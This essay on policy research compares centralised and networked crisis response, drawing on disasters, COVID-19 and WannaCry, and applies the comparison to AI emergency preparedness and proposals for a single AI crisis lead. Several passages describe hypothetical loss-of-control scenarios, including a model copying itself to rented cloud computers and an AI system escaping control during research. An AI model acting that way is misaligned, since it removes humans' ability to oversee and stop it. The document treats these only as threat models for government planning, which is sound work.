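Including smaller crises provides more cases but creates another problem. Hard crises draw in more organisations, so they are more likely to end up with a networked response. The invented figures below illustrate this effect.

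| | Small crises that went badly | Large crises that went badly | All crises that went badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single command | 8 of 80 (10%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |
| Network | 1 of 20 (5%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

The network does better than centralised command in both small and large crises, but its overall record looks nearly twice as bad because it handled most of the large ones. Researchers could correct for this if they knew how hard each crisis was before anyone responded. But the obvious measures of difficulty, such as deaths and damage, also depend on how good the response was.

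Many studies measure whether organisations shared information, agreed on a plan or felt that they had worked well together, rather than whether the response reduced harm. These measures are easier to record than lives saved, which require an estimate of what would otherwise have happened, but they are a doubtful substitute. Agencies can cooperate smoothly while evacuating the wrong area, and the Coast Guard rescued thousands of people after Hurricane Katrina despite poor coordination with other rescuers. The ideal network mapped by 25 wildfire commanders has a similar limitation, because it shows what they thought would work.

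Trust and experience further complicate these comparisons. Agencies that have worked together for years accept a common commander more readily, but they would probably also cooperate better without one. The Virginia fire crews at the Pentagon probably had both better working relationships and a single command, so either could explain a good result.

### What the 2018 review found

For *Managing Crises Collaboratively* (2018), Nohrstedt, Bynander and colleagues searched nine public administration journals and one crisis management journal for research on collaboration in crises. They kept 74 articles published between 1990 and early 2016. In their chart, 39 were mainly about the process of collaboration and 16 about its outcomes, but their text gives the share on outcomes as 14 per cent, which would be about ten articles. Fifty were case studies, and 22 of those covered a single case. Forty-one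 articles were on North America, 19 on Europe and seven on Asia, and none were on Africa or South America. Half the articles did not deal with a specific type of hazard.

The review searched for the term "collaborative", so it probably missed much of the research on responses under a single command. It could not have settled whether networks outperform hierarchies, even if more of the articles had measured outcomes. Nohrstedt and colleagues say that networks have repeatedly broken down in extreme events or disappointed the public. But they find it difficult to tell whether the networks were flawed or the events were too large, which is the problem in the table above.

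The size of a network does not settle this either. The review cites counts by Naim Kapucu and colleagues of 1,607 organisations in the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 580 in the response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, although the hurricanes affected a far larger area.

Bynander and Nohrstedt's edited collection, *Collaborative Crisis Management*, puts forward the common expectation that hierarchy suits routine emergencies and networks suit larger crises. The 2018 review reports a similar pattern for mixed structures such as the Incident Command System, which earlier studies found to work well in ordinary disasters and less well in complex ones. The conclusions of Buck and colleagues and of Leonard and Howitt agree with this, but much of the research draws on the same few American disasters, so the agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it looks.

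Nohrstedt and colleagues also expect collaboration to be most effective when a disaster gives everyone an obvious common goal, such as saving lives, that no organisation can reach alone. They expect it to become less likely during recovery, when the danger has passed and blame begins, and think it is close to impossible when a scandal threatens the organisations' survival. Researchers could test these predictions, but they concern whether organisations will collaborate, not whether a single commander would have done better.

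### Seven cases from a databank

In *Collaborative crisis management*, Parker, Nohrstedt and colleagues (2020) checked several common assumptions against the Collaborative Governance Databank, a collection of cases that researchers code with a standard questionnaire. Of the 44 cases available in August 2019, seven involved urgency, threat and uncertainty. They were the volcanic ash crisis of 2010–11, wildfires in Canada and Sweden, earthquakes in Turkey, floods in Vietnam, an outbreak of foodborne disease in Germany, and the international response to Ebola in 2014.

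The range of participants grew in six of the seven cases and stayed the same in the seventh (Vietnam), although earlier work had suggested that an emergency is a bad time to take on new partners. Responders also improvised new structures that seem to have worked reasonably well. During the ash crisis, the European Commission asked Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates European air traffic, to propose a solution. The temporary arrangement that followed became a permanent crisis cell whose members include airlines, airports and regulators. In Germany, an improvised task force developed a new method for identifying what was spreading the disease.

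Participants agreed on a shared plan in all six cases with data, including Turkey and Vietnam, where central government directed the collaboration, and the Swedish wildfire response, which began locally. Both approaches could therefore produce a plan, but these findings don't show whether the plans were good.

The most common difficulty was deciding when a higher level of government should step in. In Sweden, local and regional officials disagreed about whether they needed help from a higher level. In Canada, the fire was so severe that the municipality had to work with the province, but local officials were at first reluctant to give up control. They became more willing to do so over time, and the responders contained the fire and prevented deaths.

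Parker and colleagues call their study a *plausibility probe*, a check on whether ideas deserve a proper test. Their results also call for caution because the databank collects examples of collaboration and so leaves out crises in which nobody managed to collaborate. The finding that conflict was limited is especially weak, because the researchers inferred it mainly from whether containing conflict was a main aim of the collaboration. Officials can be in conflict even when containing it is not a main aim, as the dispute over control in Canada suggests.

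### Six governments and their structures

Comparing countries might avoid the problem of having few comparable crises, since national arrangements last for years. In *Comparing Coordination Structures for Crisis Management in Six Countries*, Christensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2016) looked at how far European governments rely on hierarchy or networks, and how administrators rate the quality of coordination. An earlier working paper, *The Governance of Wicked Issues* (2014), covers the same six countries (Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway) and draws on official organisation charts and a survey of senior civil servants.

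None of the six countries was purely centralised or purely networked. Governments had added networks to existing hierarchies, or hierarchies to existing networks, and kept both. Reforms had also changed what officials did only modestly, so a new formal structure was a poor guide to practice. This makes it hard to sort countries into "centralised" and "networked" and compare their results. The survey also measured opinions, and civil servants who like their counterparts may rate coordination highly whether or not it protects the public.

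In a separate survey of Norwegian ministries and agencies, officials thought coordination worked better within their own policy area than across areas or levels of government. Their ratings depended mostly on mutual trust, the capacity to coordinate and the level at which they worked. This suggests that a government could improve coordination without changing its structure, though trust may also result from good coordination.

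Boin and Bynander (2015), in *Explaining Success and Failure in Crisis Coordination*, observe that official committees blame a lack of coordination after almost every large crisis and prescribe more of it, yet the problem returns in the next one. They argue that these reforms often disappoint because researchers lack a shared body of knowledge about coordination, and so have no fair standard for judging it. An inquiry that finds poor coordination may therefore do little more than restate that the response went badly.

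They also describe the *upscaling dilemma*, the difficulty of agreeing when higher authorities should get involved and what they should do, which arose in the Swedish and Canadian fires. Higher authorities may push aside people who are coping if they intervene early, or leave them overwhelmed if they intervene late. Wuisman (2019), in *The Pitfalls of Crisis Coordination*, a master's thesis on three Dutch crises, found that unclear roles and an unclear division of authority contributed to failed coordination. Either a single commander or a prior agreement among equals could settle these questions.

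### COVID-19 as a test of centralisation

The COVID-19 pandemic struck nearly every country within a few months, which made it the best opportunity so far for a large comparison. One measure of its harm is *excess mortality*, the number of deaths above what would be expected from earlier years. This includes deaths that doctors never attributed to the virus. Governments reported about 7 million COVID-19 deaths, whereas The Economist estimated between 19 and 36 million excess deaths. *Does Democracy Save Lives?* (2025), a study of how political institutions affected the pandemic response, uses excess deaths per 100,000 people because official counts are inconsistent and incomplete.

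Studies disagree about whether centralisation helps. A comparison of up to 113 countries found that federal countries, in which regions have their own constitutional powers, consistently had more difficulty than unitary ones. Countries with centralised political parties did better than those with decentralised parties, but the amount of money and administrative power that governments had handed to lower levels made no reliable difference. *Federalism, intergovernmental conflict, and the COVID-19 crises in Latin America* reports that earlier research had found no clear relationship between federalism and COVID-19 deaths.

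That article tested a different explanation, conflict between levels of government. Its researchers read at least three newspapers a day for the first year of the pandemic in 18 Latin American countries and recorded these conflicts. After they adjusted for demographic and economic differences, more conflict was associated with more deaths. They also compared two federations, Argentina and Brazil, with unitary Uruguay to see how different forms of conflict and cooperation worked. The finding is plausible because people may not know which rules to follow when a president and a governor contradict each other. But a rising death toll also gives politicians more to fight about, so some of the association may run the other way.

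Part of the disagreement comes from the word "federal", which describes a country's constitution rather than how it responded. Switzerland centralised and Germany relied on cooperation between levels of government, while American states, as Toubeau points out, acted independently. A study that puts all three in one category averages three different kinds of response. Governments also changed course, as Spain did within months, so a single score for the whole pandemic would misdescribe them.

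There are also only about two dozen federations, so a few with bad records can make federalism look harmful. Some countries are large exceptions to this pattern. Peru, a unitary state, had one of the highest death rates in the world, while Australia, a federation, kept deaths very low for the first two years. Australia is an island that closed its borders early, however, and its success may owe more to that than to its division of powers. Differences in the age of the population, the date the virus arrived and the quality of hospitals could also distort comparisons.

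Measures of legal powers also miss whether regions have the money to use them. Regional governments often complain of *unfunded mandates*, the economists' term for responsibilities that come without the funds to carry them out. If one country gives its regions control of hospitals and the money to run them, and another gives them only the control, both look equally decentralised on a measure of legal powers, but the second country's regions cannot hire nurses. Researchers have since included such mismatches in a comparison of 445 regions in 26 mostly rich countries. Comparing regions instead of countries gives them far more data, but regions in the same country are not independent cases because they share a national government.

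Comparisons of a few cases allow more detail but cannot separate the possible causes. Tomić, a political scientist at the University of Zagreb, compared Italy, Germany and Sweden on decentralisation, the strictness of their rules and access to health care. With three countries and three factors, several explanations will fit the death rates equally well.

Trust may explain outcomes better than structure does. A 2022 study of 177 countries and territories in *The Lancet*, by Thomas Bollyky and colleagues, found that pandemic preparedness scores were not meaningfully related to infection rates, but that countries whose people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. If the link was causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13 per cent of infections, and doing the same for trust between people would have prevented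 about 40 per cent. These figures are rough, because trusting countries differ from others in many ways. Even so, a comparison of centralised and decentralised countries that leaves out trust could easily attribute an effect of trust to structure.

### Three crises, three kinds of response

The cases so far were mostly disasters and epidemics. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, uses three global crises as a guide to a future AI crisis, chosen partly because the responses to them differed.

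| Crisis | Main response | Already in place | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks and finance ministries intervened with emergency powers | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Stricter bank rules and a new Financial Stability Board |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | Security firms and a national cyber centre shared information, often informally | A new UK cyber centre and personal contacts | Reforms in the UK, little new international governance |
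| COVID-19 | Governments improvised separately | WHO and its emergency procedures | A WHO pandemic agreement in 2025 |

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crisis governance works best when it can use existing institutions, technical expertise and monitoring. In the financial crisis, officials understood how panic spread between banks, all the major economies were suffering at once, and central banks could lend enormous sums without building anything new. But the fast response left poorer countries that suffered from the crisis with little say in the resulting rules.

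The pandemic fits this conclusion less well. WHO had existed for over 70 years, its members had binding rules on health emergencies, and it declared an international emergency in January 2020. Governments still chose their own responses. Unlike central banks, WHO lacked the power and money to act on its own authority. It seems safer to say that existing institutions help when they can act independently, or when governments already want to follow them.

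The WannaCry attack is weak evidence for networked responses. The program locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. It disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England, and some disconnected their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough. An independent security researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web domain that the program checked. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves call the crisis avoidable, with a relatively simple solution. An attack that could not be stopped so easily would have been a better test of the network.

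Wilkinson and colleagues also judge the responses largely by the reforms that followed. This suits their question of how a crisis might lead to international rules on AI, but it gives little evidence of which response prevented the most harm. A crisis that officials handle well may even produce fewer reforms, because nobody sees a need for them.

### What holds up and what remains untested

The most consistent finding is that relationships and capacity built before a crisis are associated with better responses. This appears in the command at the Pentagon, the Norwegian survey, the trust figures from the pandemic, and the financial crisis, although "better" meant something different in each. Competent governments may have both good relationships and good results, so the evidence doesn't show how much a government would gain by investing in relationships alone. There is also weaker evidence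 that open conflict between levels of government does damage, which is consistent with the main finding.

The evidence does not show that either centralised or networked responses generally save more lives. The COVID-19 studies have the best measures of harm, but most of them classify countries by constitution rather than by how they organised their responses. Studies that look closely at how people organised a response seldom measure harm. Laboratory experiments such as ELICIT can assign people to a structure, but the participants solve a puzzle instead of managing a crisis.

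No published study seems to have compared self-organised and hierarchical responses to the same kind of emergency, with similar responders and a count of the harm each prevented. Nohrstedt and colleagues called for comparisons of the two kinds of response in 2018, as did Parker and colleagues in 2020. Researchers could make one using wildfires. If a rule sends in an outside command team once a fire passes a certain complexity score, fires just above and just below that score should be much alike, and researchers could compare how many homes burned in each group. This would need consistent scoring and agencies that followed the rule, and the result might not apply to other emergencies.

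Too few fast, technically unfamiliar, cross-border crises have occurred for even this kind of comparison. Researchers also don't know whether a single lead with real powers would have shortened the hours that hospitals spent waiting for advice during WannaCry, or would have been waiting for the same information.

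## What an AI emergency would demand of a response system

In November 2026 the United States had a run of technical failures. Microsoft's services went down for a day, a nationwide ground stop halted flights, and some banking services stopped working. Matthews's Newsweek article, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, also lists a security incident involving JPMorgan Chase's customer data. The White House told the public in *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) that the government saw no sign of a coordinated attack.

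AI probably contributed to these failures, though they were not an AI emergency. *'What the hell is going on?'* (Geller, 2026) reports that AI systems keep finding serious flaws in software, and that businesses with ageing computers struggle to keep up. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Matthews that companies were rushing out updates, that tests sometimes failed, and that this caused the outages. She described the events as a mixture of attacks and outages. A government facing an AI emergency would have to cope with the same haste and confusion, and probably with more serious damage.

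### Five features that affect the choice of structure

**Speed.** Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Matthews that organisations can either patch flaws "at machine speed" and risk breaking essential systems, or wait and leave them open to attackers who use AI. People cannot check each step at that pace. If an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) took one action a second and a person needed five minutes to judge each one, reviewing an hour of the agent's work would take 300 hours. Neither a commander nor a committee could approve the actions one by one, so the people in charge would have to set limits beforehand, let software enforce them, and keep the decision to stop the system for themselves.

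An AI emergency could do most of its damage before a developer has to report it. The WannaCry program spread round the world in less than a day. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that California gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law allows 72 hours, and the European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

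An outage and an attack can look the same at first, as Brest explained in *Former acting head of CISA explains recent disruptions* (2026). AI makes diagnosis harder because much of the evidence is inside the developer's systems. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's statements whether it has fully put its safeguards in place, and that the same model can get different results on different benchmarks. Investigators would therefore need access to the developer's records and staff, which is hard to negotiate during a crisis.

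The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) lists possible responses, such as restricting access to a model, returning to an earlier version or asking data centres to act. In most cases, only the developer or data centre operator can take these steps. Most of the companies and experts involved are unfamiliar with Australia's emergency system, and many of the models and computers are abroad.

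Suppose one faulty model helps to dispatch ambulances, schedule hospital staff and screen bank payments. Switching it off everywhere would remove the fault but also disrupt ambulance dispatch. The health ministry and the bank regulator would each see only part of the problem. Somebody has to compare the harm from the fault with the harm from the shutdown across all the sectors, which is an argument for some central capacity.

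*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Before anyone could stop the model, somebody would have to notice what had happened, and governments would have to know which agency was responsible and what legal powers it had. As in other transboundary crises, there would be no scene where a commander could take charge.

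Other crises share all these features to some extent.

| Feature | Crises that share it | How an AI emergency may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Power-grid failures, self-spreading malware | Grids have automatic protection against known faults, but the behaviour of an AI system may be unfamiliar |
| Hidden causes | Three Mile Island, the first weeks of an epidemic | Many laboratories can study a virus, but a developer can keep its model to itself |
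| Private control | Deepwater Horizon | US officials could give BP orders, but few governments have such power over a foreign developer |
| Many sectors at once | Power cuts, pandemics | A developer may be able to change its model for all users at once, which speeds up both repairs and mistakes |
| No visible site | Epidemics, volcanic ash | An AI system or its users might deliberately avoid detection |

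Malicious software is probably the closest comparison to an AI emergency. Mott, Nurse and Baker-Beall (2023), in *Preparing for future cyber crises*, compare it with COVID-19. Both spread through connected societies, and new variants keep defenders trying to catch up. They do not treat the two as equivalent, since known ransomware attacks have done far less harm than the pandemic. They also note that private companies own much of Britain's critical infrastructure.

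Officials can handle a fast crisis with automatic rules if they understand its causes, and they can investigate a puzzling one if it develops slowly. An AI emergency might be too fast to investigate and too poorly understood for automatic rules. This combination is more unusual than either feature alone. Charles Perrow saw the same difficulty in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

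### How many capabilities a government would need at once

Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out which capabilities a government would need in an AI emergency. They used a method from defence planning, in which planners collect many plausible crises and identify what each would require, rather than predicting the most likely one.

The team compiled 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of human control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class they chose three yes-or-no properties, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit every combination. They did this to limit the bias that comes from picking scenarios freely. An earlier American list had 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism.

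A *capability* in this method is an action applied to a target, for example cutting off a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, raters judged whether the scenario creates a need for it, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then graded how effective the capability would be and how much harm its use would cause.

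The team listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of those 13 at once, with no realistic substitute for any of them. A government with an independent 90 per cent chance of performing each of 12 necessary tasks would perform all 12 only about 28 per cent of the time. One strong agency would therefore not be enough if another failed to do its part.

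Preparation also mattered more for some threats than others. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber threats. Existing health and cyber agencies account for part of the difference. Capabilities that involved the companies' own models and computers were generally the hardest to improvise.

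Mengesha and colleagues then ranked the capabilities under several decision rules that a government might adopt. One rule accepts anything that helps without doing severe harm, while another accepts only capabilities with no substitute. Under most rules, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Under this rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of the 28 scenarios (about one), whereas cutting off deployed models qualified in 32 per cent (about nine). Coordination was almost always useful but rarely changed the course of the crisis, so a coordinating office would also need a quick way to get a model switched off.

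Mengesha and colleagues describe these numbers as illustrative and the ranking as tentative. The raters were members of the team, and no government has faced most of these scenarios. The team also counts a capability as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it, which raises the total. For example, if a government must detect a rogue model before containing it, both tasks count. However, 52 capabilities remain unrated, and some of those may also be necessary.

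### What governments have now

The United States still relies on a National Cyber Incident Response Plan from 2016. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a draft update in 2024 (*National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update*), and public comments closed on 14 February 2025 (CISA, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*). Matthews still called it a draft in late November 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared.

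Under the draft, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would coordinate the federal response to a major incident. The FBI would lead the investigation and counter the threat, CISA would help the affected organisations, and intelligence officials would analyse the threat. The draft's scale runs from zero ("white") to five ("black"), where five means an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. Level zero covers unconfirmed incidents as well as insignificant ones, so an undiagnosed AI failure could start there.

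The White House also has a new AI task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA has been absent from public discussion of it, and that experts say the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that CISA has prepared guidance for its staff on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

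The UK government's *The Amber Book* (2025) sets out arrangements for every type of crisis. Local responders handle an emergency first. If it becomes too large for them, one ministry leads as the Lead Government Department, and the most serious crises go to COBR, the Cabinet Office's mechanism for coordinating the whole government. Decisions stay at the lowest appropriate level. This approach suits a flood, but in an AI emergency the local responders might see only that a hospital's computers had failed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the official risk register also treats AI as a chronic risk rather than a possible acute crisis.

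For each hazard on its list, the Australian Government (2025) designates a Lead Minister, a coordinating agency and a Lead Coordinating Senior Official. For cyber incidents, the senior official is the National Cyber Security Coordinator, according to the Australian Government's *Australian Cyber Response Plan*. The Coordinator does not command the response, because other ministers and officials keep their statutory powers during a crisis.

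AI emergencies do not fit well in Australia's list of hazards. The list defines a cyber incident by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. The Strategist objects that a chatbot could coach someone through making a biological weapon without affecting any of these. The National Emergency Management Agency leads the response to a novel hazard until officials agree on someone better placed. This default at least gives everyone somebody to call in the first hour, but no national plan exists. In July 2026 the government created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, but its job is to coordinate policy, according to Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework*.

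According to The Strategist, China is the only country with a national plan for AI crises. Its February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and guidelines issued that September set out four severity levels and four response phases for incidents involving generative AI. Zhang and colleagues find, however, that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped.

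The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report, whose contributors include Chinese companies and foreign researchers, assessed 24 countries from public information. About 40 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for responding to AI incidents, coordinating the emergency, restoring systems and reviewing the response. About a quarter had such arrangements for reporting incidents, and fewer than 30 per cent for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. More than half took part in international bodies and standards work. Published arrangements may work much worse in practice, though some governments may have plans they keep secret.

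### Two episodes from 2026

Two decisions about Anthropic, an American AI developer, show who can act before there is an agreed plan. Both were precautions, so they tested whether someone could restrict access to a model, not whether anyone could contain one already doing damage.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was much better than earlier models at hacking computer systems. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company instead gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. This arrangement was close to what Provan and Kenis call a network with a lead organisation. Anthropic understood the model, controlled access to it and could act without waiting for a government to decide who was responsible.

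The drawback is that a private company chose who got help first. An organisation outside the programme might have run equally important software, but had no formal way to appeal. The arrangement also gives defenders an advantage only until another developer releases a similar model. Nobody can say how well the programme worked without a count of the attacks it prevented.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Three days later the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

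The Commerce Department's order shows that a single agency can act quickly, and that a law written for another purpose may be usable when no specific law exists. It also shows a drawback of improvising, because customers who had built a service on the models would have had to find a replacement at once.

Both restrictions depended on Anthropic's control of its own models. The Commerce Department could order a withdrawal because the company was American and could still cut off access. Such an order would do little to restrict a model that users had already downloaded, or one that a foreign company ran on computers abroad.

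## A single AI crisis lead or distributed coordination

When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, it used a power meant for controlling exports, and no emergency plan had named it as the agency to act. Several researchers want governments to decide in advance who should act and with what powers. The most centralised option is an AI crisis lead, one named official or agency with authority to direct a government's response to an AI emergency. Few published proposals go quite that far, and the proposals differ most over what the central body could order others to do.

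### Who proposes what

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal, considers three hypothetical emergencies in the United States: an AI system that escapes control while it speeds up AI research, the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) by a foreign state, and a freely available model that helps people build biological weapons. In each case the government might not hear of the danger in time. An official who did hear might not know whom to tell, or might tell a superior who did not see why it mattered. The paper proposes a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise such reports, and an AI emergency preparedness office to write plans, coordinate agencies and alert the president. It also proposes that the government halt work on a runaway system and secure its weights within 48 hours, but does not specify which agency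 would do this.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a much larger role for one agency. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would write a *national security case*, a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable risk. For example, the developer might claim that the model cannot help someone with technical skills but no security expertise find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify the agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after the incident, and the agency would coordinate emergency containment if needed. It could then investigate the model and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

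This definition lets officials act before anyone has been hurt, but it would miss any failure that the developer never thought to make a claim about. Ortega bases the scheme on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. In aviation, however, one body investigates accidents and another writes the rules. A single AI agency with both jobs might have to investigate a disaster that its own rules had failed to prevent.

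According to TIME, a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued that British officials should have the legal power to compel technology companies to share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary, adds that the report expects the risk of major incidents to grow as AI becomes more powerful and more widely used. In October 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published an outline by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues for responding to a loss of control over AI. An earlier RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends better security for models and a stronger safety culture among developers. These measures could prevent some emergencies,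 but they do not settle who should run the response to the others.

Mengesha and colleagues criticise this work for examining one class of crisis in depth at a time, although Wasil and colleagues covered three. They would choose a lead institution in advance for each class, such as biological or cyber threats, and check which working relationships with developers, suppliers and allied regulators already exist. Both steps require few resources. The Chatham House paper that compared the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 recommends national crisis response units, with government AI safety institutes as the technical authorities. It also recommends emergency powers that start automatically under conditions set beforehand and remain subject to the courts and public scrutiny.

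*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs coordination between countries, only an alert, or no international response. Three kinds of event would trigger escalation before any confirmed harm: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, of which five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. They chose the incidents and also designed the criteria, so this was a first check on the logic and a weak test of how officials would use the criteria.

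| Proposal | Central body | What it could order |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | An office that plans, coordinates and alerts the president | Nothing on its own authority |
| Ortega | One agency that receives all incident reports | Access for investigators and better safeguards; it would also coordinate containment |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | British officials with new emergency powers | Disclosure of information and limits on access to models |
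| Mengesha and colleagues | A different lead for each class of crisis | Whatever that institution's powers allow |
| Chatham House | A national crisis unit advised by a safety institute | Disclosure of data and temporary restrictions |
| Gomez and colleagues | None, only shared criteria | Nothing |

### A lead without powers

Britain has moved AI towards the centre of government but has done less about emergency powers. In July 2026 it set up a prime minister's AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), and moved the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, into the office that serves the prime minister and the Cabinet. It also split the technology department's work among three other departments. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the split a mistake that would make coordination much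 harder, and urged the prime minister to insist on clearer responsibilities. In December the think tank published *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee is meant to pursue the benefits of AI as well as manage it safely (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham was also dealing with an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had probably enabled. He told MPs that day that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (reproduced in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

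A committee chaired by the prime minister can settle arguments between ministers, but it cannot give an AI company an order the law does not allow. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report, found that Britain has no mandatory reporting of AI incidents and no power to halt the deployment of a model. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) adds that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. If Burnham named an AI crisis lead, that person would have good access to ministers but very little power to give orders.

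### Arguments for a single lead

An AI failure may leave no time to consult. If the health, finance and energy ministries all have to agree before anyone asks a developer to switch off a model, the request waits for the slowest ministry. James Schwartz's decision to command alone at the Pentagon supports having a single lead, but the Californian wildfires spread faster than their commanders could respond. Reporting to a lead also takes time, so a lead speeds up only the decisions that would otherwise need agreement.

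Developers and allied governments also need someone to call. After Hurricane Katrina, local officials had no single point of contact because there were three rival federal commands. A single contact point does not require a single decision-maker. It does need enough staff to read every message, which the Norwegian police lacked in 2011, and those staff need permission to pass urgent messages straight to whoever can act on them. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on an online forum, raises the related questions of who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency and who speaks to the public.

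Few officials can judge a company's account of its own model, so it makes sense to put those who can in one place. Leonard and Howitt list scarce expertise as one condition for central decisions, and AI clearly meets it. They also list fast and accurate reports, but it is doubtful that AI meets this condition because the evidence is inside the companies. A central team of AI experts would need its own evidence, as did the scientists who estimated the oil flow in the Gulf of Mexico. To get it, the team would need access to the model and its records, which the AI Security Institute can now get only if a company agrees.

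The best reason for having a single lead is to settle disputes. Suppose a faulty model is giving hospitals slightly wrong staff rotas and sending payments to the wrong accounts. The banks want it off, while the hospitals would rather put up with the errors than lose the rotas. Both positions are reasonable, and sharing information won't make their interests the same. In Alonso and colleagues' theory, central decisions work better in such a case, because each side strongly prefers its own outcome and a system that is either on or off for everyone forces them to coordinate. If the developer can disconnect only the banks, however, much of the dispute disappears, so a lead should ask whether this is possible before choosing between the two sides.

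### Arguments for distributed coordination

The people who know most are spread across many organisations. Only the developer's engineers can see what changed in the model, and only a hospital's managers know which wards can currently work on paper. Chatham House notes that private companies control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. This spread of knowledge is a strong objection to a lead who wants to make every decision, but a weaker one to a lead who asks for particular facts, as the American energy secretary's team did when it had BP fit the pressure sensor.

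A single lead can also be overloaded or wrong. A deputy with full authority would shorten the queue of requests but do little to prevent errors. Errors at the centre spread widely, as happened when officials believed false reports after Katrina. A mistaken order to shut down a model could affect every user within minutes. A lead should therefore prefer steps that are easy to reverse and hear from at least two teams that do not depend on the same data.

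No lead has authority over everyone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that firms in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Even with a national mandate, Thad Allen could not command the Gulf states' governors. But a network of equals has no authority over foreign developers either, so these limits are a reason to expect less of a lead, not to do without one. The danger is that the public will expect more and the lead will take the blame, as Michael Brown did after Katrina. A government that appoints an AI lead should therefore publish a list of what the lead cannot order.

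The argument about local fallback is the hardest to answer. A hospital that sees its AI system making dangerous mistakes should be able to disconnect it without asking anyone, unlike the staff on Black Saturday who had to wait for permission to warn the public. This rules out a lead whose approval everyone must wait for, but it allows one who decides only what local organisations cannot.

### One fault in hospitals, payments and power

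Suppose that hospitals, payment firms and power companies use the same AI agent to handle routine requests. At nine one morning, its developer releases an update that makes the agent delete requests it mistakes for duplicates. Hospitals lose requests for patient transfers, payment firms lose wage payments, and power companies lose reports of damaged lines. By the time a hospital notices, the fault has done 10 units of harm, and the total doubles every hour as the update reaches more users.

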